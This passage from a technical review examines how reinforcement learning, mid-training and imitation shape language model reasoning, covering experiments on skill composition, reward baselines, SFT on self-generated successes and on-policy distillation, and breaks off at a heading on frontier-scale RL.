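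There is less evidence for agentic work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that recordings of agents at work accounted for most of the benefit of mid-training for programming agents, measured after SFT. It reports only one short RL run, because it was hard to clearly improve on a strong SFT model at the smaller size, and RL on the larger model cost too much. More developers now publish what outsiders need for such comparisons. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, comes with checkpoints from every major stage and the data mixtures used to train them.

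Some of the credit for mid-training can also belong to RL, because much of the dense data comes from models that RL had already trained. *OctoThinker*'s long solutions include a collection distilled from DeepSeek's models, and its developers list doing without such data as future work. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on 1.15 trillion tokens, for which existing models wrote many different solutions to hard problems. An earlier model may have needed many attempts to find a good method, but the next model can learn it from the earlier model's written solutions, with a correction at every token.

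## Models trained from scratch: whether RL can teach new combinations

Researchers who train small models on data they control can check whether a model was trained on a given kind of problem before RL, which they cannot do with Qwen or Llama. They can then test separately whether RL can teach a model a new part, such as a fact or operation it has never seen, and whether RL can teach it to combine parts it already has. Experiments on public models tend to conflate the two.

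### Why a combination takes few bits

Suppose a model knows 25 operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a string or removing its vowels. Choosing two operations to apply in order, with repeats allowed, means picking one of 25 × 25 = 625 pairs, which takes log₂ 625 = 9.3 bits. Each further operation adds 4.6 bits, so a chain of five takes 23 bits. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gives the general formula, in which |H| basic skills and T steps make |H|ᵀ composite tasks, too many to learn one at a time.

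Now suppose the model has to learn a new operation that replaces each letter with another according to an arbitrary table. There are 26! such tables, so specifying one takes 88 bits. The number of guesses needed increases even more than the number of bits. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" would need about 313 guesses on average to find the correct pair of known operations, but about 2 × 10²⁶ to find the table if each guess had to get the whole alphabet right.

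Whether a part counts as new depends on what the model has already learned. A table that moves every letter three places along the alphabet may also be new to the model. But if the model can already apply alphabetical shifts, it only has to learn which of the 25 shifts to use, which takes 4.6 bits.

The task is easier still when the question names both operations, because the model doesn't have to store the pair. It needs only the general rule of working out the inner operation and passing the result to the outer one. That rule covers all 625 pairs and all 15,625 chains of three.

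### Word problems with a known history

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem starts as a graph in which every node is a quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which others. A program then fills in the numbers and turns the graph into a story.

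In one example, Westhaven has 3 elementary schools, 3 high schools and 2 medical schools, for a total of 8. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, or 16. Evervale has 22 schools in total, with 2 more elementary schools than high schools. If x is the number of high schools in Evervale, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2. The problem doesn't include the rule that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model has to supply that step.

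The researchers controlled difficulty by changing the number of arithmetic operations, and context by setting the same kind of problem in zoos, schools or film festivals. They checked the reasoning with a second program that converted the model's solution back into a graph. They counted an attempt as correct only if every required quantity had the right value and dependencies. This rules out the lucky answers that complicate pass@k on public mathematics tests.

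Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model could solve nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges, with a reward based only on the final answer.

On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems were used for training. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved results on problems with 15 to 20, which the model had not seen at any stage. Rewards stagnated when the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, because the model almost never solved one. They also stagnated when the problems were so easy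 that the model had little left to learn.

Zhang and colleagues use this pattern to explain the dispute over pass@k on public models. If pretraining has already covered a test thoroughly, RL can only make the model more reliable on it. Gains at high k should appear on problems just beyond what pretraining covered, which they call the model's "edge of competence".

Training could raise pass@128 as much as it did in the experiment just by making each step more reliable, so the gain doesn't prove that the model has learned a new way to reason. Suppose a problem has 17 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem on 0.6¹⁷ ≈ 0.017% of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 2%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 80%, the model solves the problem on about 2.3% of attempts, and its pass@128 rises to about 95%.

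Two kinds of evidence suggest that RL does more than this. Zhang and colleagues compared the graphs behind the models' correct solutions with graphs from a familiar context. The simpler solutions mostly repeated known structures, but those with 11 to 20 operations were more often new. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate the effect of a problem's length from that of its structure, using Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. They drew each solution as a tree of sub-calculations. RL improved results on tree shapes absent from training as well as on larger sets of numbers. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and trees that were deep on the right-hand side remained difficult. If only the number of steps mattered, trees of the same depth should have been about equally hard.

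### How much exposure transfer needs

Another experiment tested whether RL could carry a skill into an unfamiliar context. During pretraining, the model saw problems of every difficulty in context A, but only the simplest problems, those with two operations, in context B. RL then trained the model on equal numbers of problems from both contexts, with 2 to 20 operations.

RL failed to improve results in context B when that context made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The two-operation examples taught the model the vocabulary and basic relations of context B, though they could not have shown it how to solve a 20-operation problem there. RL could then combine that vocabulary and those relations with the longer reasoning from context A.

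The amount of exposure a model needs depends on what the examples contain, so the 1% figure isn't a general threshold. In another version of the experiment, context B again made up only 0.1% of pretraining, but those examples covered the full range of difficulty. The model improved substantially in context B even when RL used no problems from it. Even 1% can be a lot of text. If the share counts tokens, 1% of 10 billion is 100 million tokens about one context.

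When pretraining had included only the simplest examples from the unfamiliar context (context B), RL also needed some examples from it. With 1% exposure to context B in pretraining, RL brought little transfer if only 0–1% of the RL problems came from that context. Raising that share to 10% increased pass@128 in context B by more than 76 points, and raising it further added little.

RL also helped most when pretraining included a moderate share of hard problems. When 20% of the pretraining problems came from the harder end of the range, RL added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, the largest relative improvement of the mixtures tested. With almost no hard problems in pretraining, the model had learned too little for RL to build on. When pretraining included many hard problems, the model started from a higher level and RL added less.

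### Dividing a fixed budget

Because the researchers controlled every stage, they could also compare mid-training with RL at the same estimated compute, a comparison missing from the work on Llama in the previous section. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

T = (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each and L the length of an attempt in tokens. Ordinary training takes the compute of three passes through the model per token. RL adds one pass to generate the token and another through a reference copy of the model, which gives the factor of 5/3. A run of 100 updates, each on 1,024 problems with six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt, takes as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

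Mid-training used worked solutions, mostly with 11 to 14 operations, and RL used problems with the same mix of difficulty. On the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points. Giving RL most of the budget worked best on these problems, while giving it 20% produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

When RL gets 80% of a budget of 2.1 billion tokens, mid-training supplies about 420 million tokens of worked solutions and RL supplies about 490,000 verdicts. The model receives roughly 850 tokens of worked solutions for every verdict, even though mid-training has only a fifth of the compute.

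The advantage depends on the budget and the measure. At 8.4 billion tokens and above, RL alone had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the mixture with 80% RL still had the best pass@1. The formula counts every attempt as if it were the maximum length. If the real attempts were shorter, RL used less than its share of the compute, and the comparison would somewhat disadvantage RL.

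In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, which raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points. This reward is easy to calculate here because a program wrote each problem, so every correct step is known.

### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition more directly, though they used an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose pretraining data they did not control. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, with uninformative names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas".

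The order of functions matters. Another function appends a reversed copy of a string. Applying func_16 and then this function turns "tiheass" into "tiheassaehit", but applying this function first gives "tiheasaehit".

The researchers first taught Llama the individual functions. They gave it each function's definition, collected its correct solutions, removed the definitions from the prompts and trained it on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. After that, the prompts contained only the functions' names, so the model had to recall what each function did. The researchers then trained it with RL on pairs of functions, rewarding it when the final string was correct. They tested it on pairs from a separate group of functions, which it had learned individually but never combined during RL.

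| Training after the single-function stage | Accuracy on two functions (%) | Accuracy on three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Repeated SFT on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four from about 1% to 15%, though training included no chains longer than two. On chains of five, a model trained with RL on both single functions and pairs beat the first-stage model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. But on single functions and pairs, the gap shrank as the number of attempts grew, as it did in Yue and colleagues' tests of public models.

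The model had not mastered composition. If it applied each function correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 0.8² = 64% of pairs and 0.8³ = 51% of chains of three. It solved only 27% of those chains, perhaps partly because some functions lengthen the string, which makes the next function harder to apply.

Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the models' mistakes on chains of three. The three models without RL on pairs ignored the composition in more than half of their answers and misread its structure in over 35%. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and most of its answers failed because it applied a single function wrongly.

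This change may be smaller than "new skill" implies. Llama's training data probably included many nested function calls in code, and most of the 25 functions are ordinary programming exercises under new names. The 116,000 single-function examples may also have trained it to apply only one function per question, in which case RL could have restored a habit that those examples had suppressed. The experiment shows that the trained model could not readily compose these functions before RL, but not that Llama had never learned to compose functions.

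The improvement carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues taught some versions of the model the basic skills of Countdown through SFT, then used RL only on the string functions. Accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% after RL that included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% after RL on single functions. A model that had learned to combine functions but had not been taught the Countdown skills failed completely.

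The poor result for SFT applies only to training on solutions the model found itself. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) first trained a model on worked solutions to composed problems, which alone raised accuracy on chains of four string functions to about 40%, or 48% with an easier set of functions. RL then raised these scores to about 50% and 61%. Without the worked solutions, RL stayed below 3% even with twice the token budget, because correct attempts were too rare to learn from.

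Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found similar evidence in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a model whose pretraining data they knew. They pretrained it on basic rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then trained it with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. SFT on the model's own correct solutions improved it early on, then stopped improving it.

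### Puzzles with missing combinations

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* uses puzzles to look more closely at what a model can do before RL. It trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text, then on a fixed set of worked solutions containing 510 million tokens. In each puzzle, several people live on different floors of a tower. The model learns who is whose best friend and uses clues such as "Zoe lives 3 floors above Ella" to work out where everyone lives.

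The worked solutions included clues about a named person's best friend and clues about the person on the highest floor, but never "the best friend of the person on the highest floor", which combines the two. They also left out two other families of combinations. All three families appeared in the RL problems, so the model could practise them during RL, but it had no examples of how to solve them.

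The table shows the average of two RL runs for the configuration with the best final accuracy among those that kept mid-training and RL separate. The last two rows come from a longer RL run that included larger puzzles.

| Test puzzles | Pass@1 before RL (%) | Pass@1 after RL (%) | Pass@16 before RL (%) | Pass@16 after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 people | 1.86 | 24.54 | 12.77 | 73.51 |
| 10–11 people | 0.03 | 16.91 | 0.37 | 64.80 |
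| 12 people | 0.00 | 5.58 | 0.00 | 35.90 |

Before RL, the same model solved 87% of new puzzles with 8 or 9 people when they used only familiar kinds of clue. It solved only 1.86% of those with the unfamiliar combinations, so knowing the parts was not enough. After RL, the model was more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt than it had been in 16 attempts before. Guessing cannot explain the gain, because eight people can occupy eight floors in 40,320 ways and the model earned a reward only if it put everyone on the right floor.

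Easier problems probably made the gains on larger puzzles possible. At the start, fewer than 1 in 250 groups on puzzles with 10 or 11 people would have contained a success. But about two-thirds of the problems in that run were smaller, and nearly a third contained only familiar clues, so the model could earn rewards while it improved. Neither mid-training nor RL included puzzles with 12 people.

As with *OctoThinker*'s models, the score before RL poorly predicted the score afterwards. The starting model with the highest initial accuracy, 2.09%, reached only 12.24% after RL, half the final accuracy of the model that started at 1.86%. The researchers got their best results by mixing the worked solutions into the end of pretraining and into RL, instead of training on them in a separate stage. But they tried many more mixed configurations than separate ones, so the mixed approach had more chances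 to produce a high score.

### Where RL did not find the combination

Other experiments found much less composition. *OMEGA* (2025) applied RL to separate mathematical skills, and models often exceeded 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required combining two. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to the training problems, which never rewarded combining skills. Their own model also failed when RL used only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on individual skills did not reliably help with composed tasks, although training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills.

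Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that RL selected among existing strategies and did not produce new ones. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols replaced the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could work forwards from the start, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the result, which suits the second.

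Before RL, models that had learned only to work forwards or only to work backwards, and a model that had learned both but chose between them at random, all scored about 80% on easy problems. After RL on harder problems, the model with both strategies exceeded 95%, while the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Choosing one of two strategies for each of two kinds of problem takes only 2 bits of information. Working backwards would have helped the forward-only model greatly, but it did not learn to do so during RL.

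*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) conflicts more directly with Yuan and colleagues. Ma and Anand trained Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion weights to write programs from a fixed set of operations. A few examples with no shortcut solution were enough for SFT to teach composition. RL preserved that ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

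Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. The string problems name the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. A model that writes a program has to find the combination itself, and with 25 operations to choose from, each extra step would multiply the number of possible combinations by 25. RL could teach a model to carry out deeper combinations even if the model still rarely finds one by chance.

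### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that RL with a right-or-wrong reward can make a model solve combinations it almost never solved before, without anyone showing it a solution. But this can fail when the model lacks one of the parts to be combined, when the training problems are too hard for it to solve any, or when none of them require a combination. Because the researchers changed one stage of training at a time, they can attribute these differences in outcome to the training, which comparisons between Qwen and Llama do not allow.

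These experiments cannot show how much of a large model's improvement comes from new combinations. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model has thousands of times as many weights as the models trained from scratch here, and it was pretrained on more than a thousand times as much text as the word-problem models. That text may already have included most useful combinations of mathematical methods, in which case RL would mainly have made the model use them more reliably. A large model might also combine familiar parts without any RL.

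Artificial tasks also have a known list of parts, and every problem can be solved with them. Neither is guaranteed in research mathematics or software engineering. A proof may need a definition that nobody has written down, and no one knows in advance whether expressing it with familiar methods would take 10 bits or 10,000. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in real tasks are harder to separate, and leave tests in mathematics, programming and science for future work. Published training data would help with such tests but would not be enough, because researchers would still have to decide when two solutions in trillions of tokens of text count as the same combination.

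## Rewards compared with imitation: whether the bits are better aimed

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions, repeated SFT on a model's own correct solutions reached 15% accuracy on pairs of functions, while RL reached 64%. Counting bits alone seems to predict the opposite. Beren Millidge, who called RL's success "profoundly mystifying" in an essay, treats this contrast as his main clue, though he gives no figures for it. He at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, then proposed in July 2026 that Ord's count is right but leaves out what the bits are about.

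### Few bits, all about the task

Pretraining teaches a model to predict everything in a text, including the names in a story, the choice between "big" and "large", and the layout of a proof. Millidge argues that very little of this affects whether the model can solve a given problem, so pretraining has a low signal-to-noise ratio for that problem. RL has a high one because its reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeds.

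A simple model shows why the ratio matters. Suppose each training example pushes the weights by an amount s in the direction that improves the task, and by a random amount of typical size σ for unrelated reasons. After n examples, the useful pushes add up to ns and the random ones to about σ√n, so

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √n × s/σ

If one kind of example has ten times as much noise for the same signal, you need a hundred times as many examples to get an equally clear direction. But the noise averages out, so enough poorly aimed text can still teach the task. Pretraining must have done this to some extent, or base models would never solve the problems that RL starts from.

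Even an accurate reward can produce a noisy update, because GRPO reinforces irrelevant tokens along with useful ones. Millidge concedes in a footnote that the reward signal may have high variance, and says that whether this is worse than the noise in pretraining probably depends on the circumstances.

Millidge compares RL with lowering the learning rate in pretraining. At a constant learning rate, the random part of each update eventually keeps the weights moving around, and the model can't learn distinctions finer than this noise. When developers lower the rate, the loss falls sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps and then levels off again. Smaller steps allow more examples to average out before the weights have moved far. Millidge suggests that RL also improves the ratio of signal to noise, but by narrowing the objective. A lower learning rate makes the model slightly better at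 predicting all kinds of text, while RL concentrates the improvement on one kind of task, which would explain why its gains are both fast and uneven. Shiromani's measurements fit the account of pretraining, since late pretraining moved the weights in directions little better than random, but the extension to RL remains an analogy.

The same account also explains why older RL was slow. A program that learned Atari video games from scratch had to work out from the score alone what the objects on the screen were, how they moved and which actions helped. A person trying the game already knows how to see and act, and needs only a few bits to adapt. Pretraining puts a language model in the person's position. Millidge adds that larger networks did little for the older programs because the programs received too little information to fill them. Consistent with this, Morris and colleagues cite a result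 in which six neurons were enough to play some Atari games. However, the Atari comparison doesn't show that reward bits are better aimed than any others, because scarce bits and a poor starting point are enough to explain the slow learning.

Morris and colleagues propose a similar idea, which they call signal separation, to explain why RL worked with 13 trained parameters and SFT did not. Over many fresh attempts, rewards reinforce the features that help an attempt succeed, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel. An example answer in SFT comes without a reward, so the model has to treat its wording and reasoning as equally important and store both. This explanation depends on how much the adapter can store, whereas Millidge's is about noise in the updates. The experiment doesn't cleanly test either explanation, because the RL and SFT runs also differed in where their training text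 came from.

### When imitation is a policy gradient

SFT on a model's own successes looks like the right test, because it keeps the source of the text the same. But it turns out to be almost the same method as RL. Let p be the pass rate on a problem, y an attempt and R its reward, 1 if correct and 0 if not. The policy gradient is

∇p = average of R ∇ log π(y)

Wrong attempts have R = 0 and drop out. For n attempts, this leaves

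(1/n) × Σ ∇ log π(y), summed over the correct attempts only

Since log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, this is also the SFT update on the correct attempts, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. So SFT on fresh correct attempts is a policy gradient with a 0-or-1 reward and nothing subtracted from it.

The loss on every token adds no information about the task, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only outside information is which attempts to keep, and the verdicts already supply that. If the samples are fresh, SFT on successes and RL receive the same bits, so comparing them can't show which kind of bit is better. Millidge concludes from SFT's poor results that dense information must be badly aimed, but this assumes that SFT on successes supplies information as densely as pretraining does.

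Any difference in results must come from how the two methods use the verdicts. RL usually subtracts a baseline b, such as the group's average reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over all attempts:

∇p = average of (R − b) ∇ log π(y)

With b = p, each success has a weight of 1 − p and each failure a weight of −p. On average, successes and failures push in the same direction, with successes contributing a share 1 − p of the average push and failures a share p. At a pass rate of 10%, 90% of the push comes from successes, but at a pass rate of 90% only 10% does.

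The baseline also reduces noise. Suppose a solution can open with "First" or "To begin", and the choice has no effect on success. Without a baseline, every correct attempt reinforces whichever opening it used. The variance of these accidental updates is proportional to the pass rate p without a baseline and to p(1 − p) with one, so the baseline reduces it by 10% at a pass rate of 10% and by 90% at a pass rate of 90%. An accidental preference makes the favoured opening more common in the next batch, so the noise can gradually reduce the variety of the model's answers.

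SFT may also weight the problems differently. If it keeps just one correct answer for each problem the model has solved, the average update is roughly ∇p/p, which gives rarely solved problems more influence. If the developer collects the answers once and trains on them for a long time, they stop resembling what the current model would write, and the equivalence no longer holds.

### Failures, baselines and fresh samples

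Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared several of these variants on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, the model made four attempts at each of 1,024 problems. RAFT, their version of SFT on successes, kept the correct attempts, trained on them and then sampled new ones. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, in per cent:

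| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT: SFT on successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++: the same, with clipping and a correction for staleness | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce: +1 for a success, −1 for a failure | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama. As Millidge says, SFT on successes did worse than RL, but the gap was less than a point after correcting for the several updates made on each batch. That correction added 3.8 points on Qwen.

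RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first. After about 100 rounds its progress slowed, and by then its answers had become much less varied. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps mainly by keeping the model exploring. A looser upper limit on clipping preserved more variety and improved RAFT++ late in training, so training on failures is not the only way to maintain exploration.

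Xiong and colleagues found that failures can also do harm. Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to a 0-or-1 reward with a fixed baseline of one half. When every attempt at a problem fails, this method makes everything the model wrote less likely, with no success to show what would have been better. Removing such problems improved Reinforce more than any other single change, and they credit most of GRPO's advantage to the fact that it ignores these problems automatically. But subtracting the average reward across attempts at a problem also gives these problems zero weight, and that change alone did not raise the reward, which fits their explanation poorly.

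Smaller models depended more on the baseline. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,800 GSM8K problems with eight attempts at each. These are their scores on the GSM8K test, in per cent:

| Training signal | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
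|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| Raw rewards, no baseline | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| Group baseline, no clipping | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| GRPO, successes only | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |

Comparing each attempt with its group instead of using the raw reward added 8.4, 9.1 and 2.2 points. The same checker judged the attempts in both cases, so the difference lies in how training used its verdicts. The raw rewards included 0.1 for correct formatting, which slightly reinforced some wrong answers. Removing negative feedback was disastrous only for the smallest model and lowered the scores of the other two by less than 2 points, although Carrino and colleagues call such feedback essential.

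Their version of RAFT lowered the smallest model's score to 14.1%, while training on raw rewards raised it to 44.7%. The two methods should behave alike when they use fresh samples and the same weighting, so something else in the procedure must be responsible for the difference. As described, this RAFT keeps the highest-ranked answer to every problem, so it would keep a wrong answer whenever all eight attempts fail.

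Pari and colleagues separated the effect of training on failures from the effect of training on fresh samples by comparing four methods, which used either fresh samples or fixed answers, with or without failures. Training on fresh successes alone behaved much like GRPO. Both reached higher accuracy on the new task than the methods that used fixed answers, and both stayed closer to the original model. In Lambert's summary, the source of the samples explains the difference, and failures have no discernible effect. That is compatible with the results on small models if failures matter mainly for stability, but the experiment was mainly meant to measure forgetting, not to find the best method for learning mathematics.

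The staleness of the training answers strongly affects how much a model forgets. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on correct answers that the models had written before training began. When this SFT matched RL's gain on the target task, it damaged other abilities more. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but kept the model from reaching the same accuracy. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented much of the forgetting.

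Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a drop in performance that only noise can plausibly explain. The lab trained Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered answers to general prompts, and every practical learning rate lowered its score on a test of following instructions. These answers contained nothing for the model to learn, and the average update at the start was zero. But each batch differed by chance from the model's full range of answers. Training on those differences changed the model, so the stored answers no longer matched what it would write. Next-token training can therefore add harmful noise, as Millidge argues, but the poor results of SFT on successes don't show that noise is its main weakness.

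Better-chosen examples can remove imitation's disadvantage. Pari and colleagues trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They calculated which perfectly accurate labeling was closest to what the network already did. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. Both SFT runs used the ordinary supervised loss, so the choice of what to imitate made the difference.

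### A grade for every token

On-policy distillation is a way to combine fresh samples with dense feedback. A smaller "student" model writes an attempt, and a "teacher" model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The advantage of a token is

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is log₂(0.1/0.4) = −2 bits, and training makes the token less likely. This token-by-token feedback shows where an attempt went wrong, unlike a single score for the whole attempt. Because the student wrote the text, it also learns to handle situations that its own mistakes lead to and that rarely appear in a teacher's solutions.

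Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by applying RL to Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, then using the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, the lab estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. Even distillation on 5,120 attempts at a single problem, a limit from calculus, came close to the teacher's score.

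This speed-up measures how much less work it takes to copy a solution than to find one. RL had to produce the teacher first, so anyone starting without a teacher would have to do both. Thinking Machines Lab describes RL as using most of its computation to search for strategies and only a little to store them. The result still shows that the one-bit limit slows training, because both methods took the same base model to about the same score, and the one with a grade on every token needed far fewer updates.

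Distillation can also beat RL when the teacher is a different model. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the Qwen team for a model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions:

| Further training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | not reported |
| RL | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce this and raised a student model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. It estimated that SFT on more of a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, although that estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 examples to 2 million.

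Plain imitation can also be very effective. According to Thinking Machines Lab, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, and they reached 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024. The models received a loss on every token of text they had not written, which should have worked badly if most next-token information were useless for mathematics. It worked because RL had already made DeepSeek-R1 good at mathematics, so predicting its next token often meant predicting a useful step.

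A dense signal can also improve a model less than pass-or-fail rewards do. In the Stanford course project *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of reward, changing nothing else in the training method. In 100 updates of 16 attempts each, pass-or-fail rewards raised accuracy from 37.5% to 52%, while on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B raised it to 43%. The 1,600 pass-or-fail rewards carried at most 1,600 bits, far fewer than the teacher's grades could have carried.

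The teacher was probably unsuitable. Its answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, but the student could write no more than 1,536, and the student's attempts grew towards that limit as it learned to imitate the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab had found distillation most efficient when the teacher's behaviour was already within the student's range. The project was also small, with 100 test problems, so it shows only that distillation can do worse than training on a verdict in one badly matched case.

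The third reward in the same project came from a model that scored each line of reasoning for plausibility without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy rose to 48%, then fell to zero in every run. The method added up the scores of all remaining lines, which first made the updates far too large. The student then learned to write more and more lines and stopped giving answers. Gernitis attributes the collapse to how the reward was constructed, since distillation gave even denser feedback and remained stable.

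A simpler case is the number-memorising experiment in *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*. With ten possible numbers, the network took 19 episodes to memorise the right one when told only whether each guess was right or wrong, but 7,004 when it earned partial credit for close guesses. The blog post attributes the slower learning to the network collecting partial credit without finding the answer, though a poorly tuned method could have the same effect.

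A teacher's grades, too, may be less reliable on long tasks. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post with nearly the same title as Thinking Machines Lab's article, discusses a later paper that found the token-by-token estimate brittle over long attempts.

### Easier to check than to produce

Learning from a teacher has the advantage that someone has already done the search. RL has to search with only a checker, which may contain very little information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studied a related puzzle in training on human preferences. One approach trains a language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. Another first uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then trains the language model on new answers that the reward model has judged.

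The second approach can't use more information about people's preferences than the first, because the reward model learned only from the original pairs and the language model's new answers contain no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same best solution if the reward model and the language model can represent equivalent functions and training finds the exact optimum.

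In practice, the longer route worked better on writing summaries. Both routes used the same pairs, starting model and optimiser. In the longer one, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. The resulting models won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Adding nearly twice as many texts again brought almost no further improvement, which counts against the idea that redundant samples help just by making the optimisation easier.

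Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If simple rules take fewer examples to learn, it is easier to learn the checker from the available data and compute good behaviour from it than to learn the behaviour directly. Training then needs to consider only behaviour that is best according to some simple checker, instead of everything the model could do. In support of this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summarising model chose summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the summarising model.

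Their experiments concern preferences, but they note that a similar argument applies to checkable problems, where the gap can be even wider because the checker doesn't have to be learned. The computation used to generate attempts makes up for what the verdict leaves out, which explains how a few outside bits can produce a complicated change in behaviour. This explanation doesn't assume that next-token information is mostly noise.

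Whether dense or well-aimed feedback matters more depends on what the developer already has. With a good teacher whose methods the student can follow, learning from a grade on every token takes much less computation than learning from pass-or-fail verdicts, because RL has to rediscover what the teacher already knows. If the teacher is a poor match, or the only dense grader rewards reasoning that merely looks right, a correct verdict can be more useful than thousands of grades. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no teacher for the hardest problems. It can still use dense training to pass on what RL finds, but the search itself has to rely on whatever can be checked.

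## Frontier models: what larger RL runs have shown

The amount of compute RL needs matters most for the strongest models, because their developers have no better model to copy and must do the search themselves. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated this amount from charts that OpenAI had published. He concluded that developers must increase RL compute 10,000-fold to get the same improvement as from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

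### OpenAI's two slopes

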